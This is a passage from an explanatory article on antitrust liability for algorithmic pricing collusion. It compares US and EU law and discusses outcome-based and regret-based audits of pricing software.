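Liability under these rules does not depend on whether an agent is strategic or a local optimiser. Two independent Q-learning programs that learned to retaliate would probably be lawful under the Sherman Act, because nobody made an agreement. A landlord that accepts every software recommendation without considering its competitors could be liable if the software uses their confidential data.

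#### The European Union

EU law also requires some form of coordination, but not a formal agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court of Justice held that firms may still adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), it held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. The simulations with simple learners make that harder to show because they provide another explanation.

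Firms' use of shared software can help establish that they coordinated. In *Eturas* (2016), a booking platform told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they distanced themselves from it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add that a firm cannot avoid liability on the ground that an algorithm set its prices.

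Article 102 can apply to unfairly high prices even without coordination, but only if the firms are dominant, individually or together. The Commission's new framework on dominant firms (also described by Legal 500) concerns conduct that excludes competitors. Two small sellers whose programs independently settled on a price of 1.80 would probably fall outside both Article 101 and Article 102.

### Whether to hold firms liable for results alone

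Regulators could close this gap by holding a firm liable whenever its program produces a sufficiently bad result, without requiring proof of agreement or intent. If nobody told the program to collude, the firm's intentions are poor evidence of what the program does. Liability would also give firms a reason to check their programs, because a seller that profits from a stuck price otherwise has none.

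If a supra-competitive price triggers liability, some sellers will be liable even though they are competing. Suppose a rival is stuck at 1.80 and a seller undercuts it at 1.61. The seller's price is supra-competitive, but it is the best response to the rival's price and takes customers from the rival. To avoid liability, the seller would have to charge 1.473, and its profit would fall from 0.364 to 0.340 per period because of a mistake its rival made. Under a standard based on regret, the rival would be flagged and the seller would not.

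A regret standard also weakens Breyer's objection. A court cannot easily order a manager to ignore competitors' reactions, but a programmer can build a pricing program that ignores them, as domination-avoiding learners do. Each firm can then comply on its own by choosing such software.

Another objection is that a firm may be unable to foresee the result for which it is liable, because small changes in a program's settings can decide whether prices end up high. Regulators could respond by ordering a firm that fails an audit to change its program, and penalising it only if it doesn't. Judging firms by results can also excuse recklessness. In an example from the follow-up by Hartline and colleagues, a seller flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and happens to pick the competitive one. The seller passes the audit because only the outcome counts.

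The hardest problems are practical. An auditor may punish a firm for honest pricing if it underestimates the firm's costs, and will miss dishonest pricing if it allows too wide a range of costs. The audit also currently needs so much data that competitive sellers in most markets could not prove their innocence. For now, regret is better suited to choosing which sellers to investigate than to deciding who is liable.
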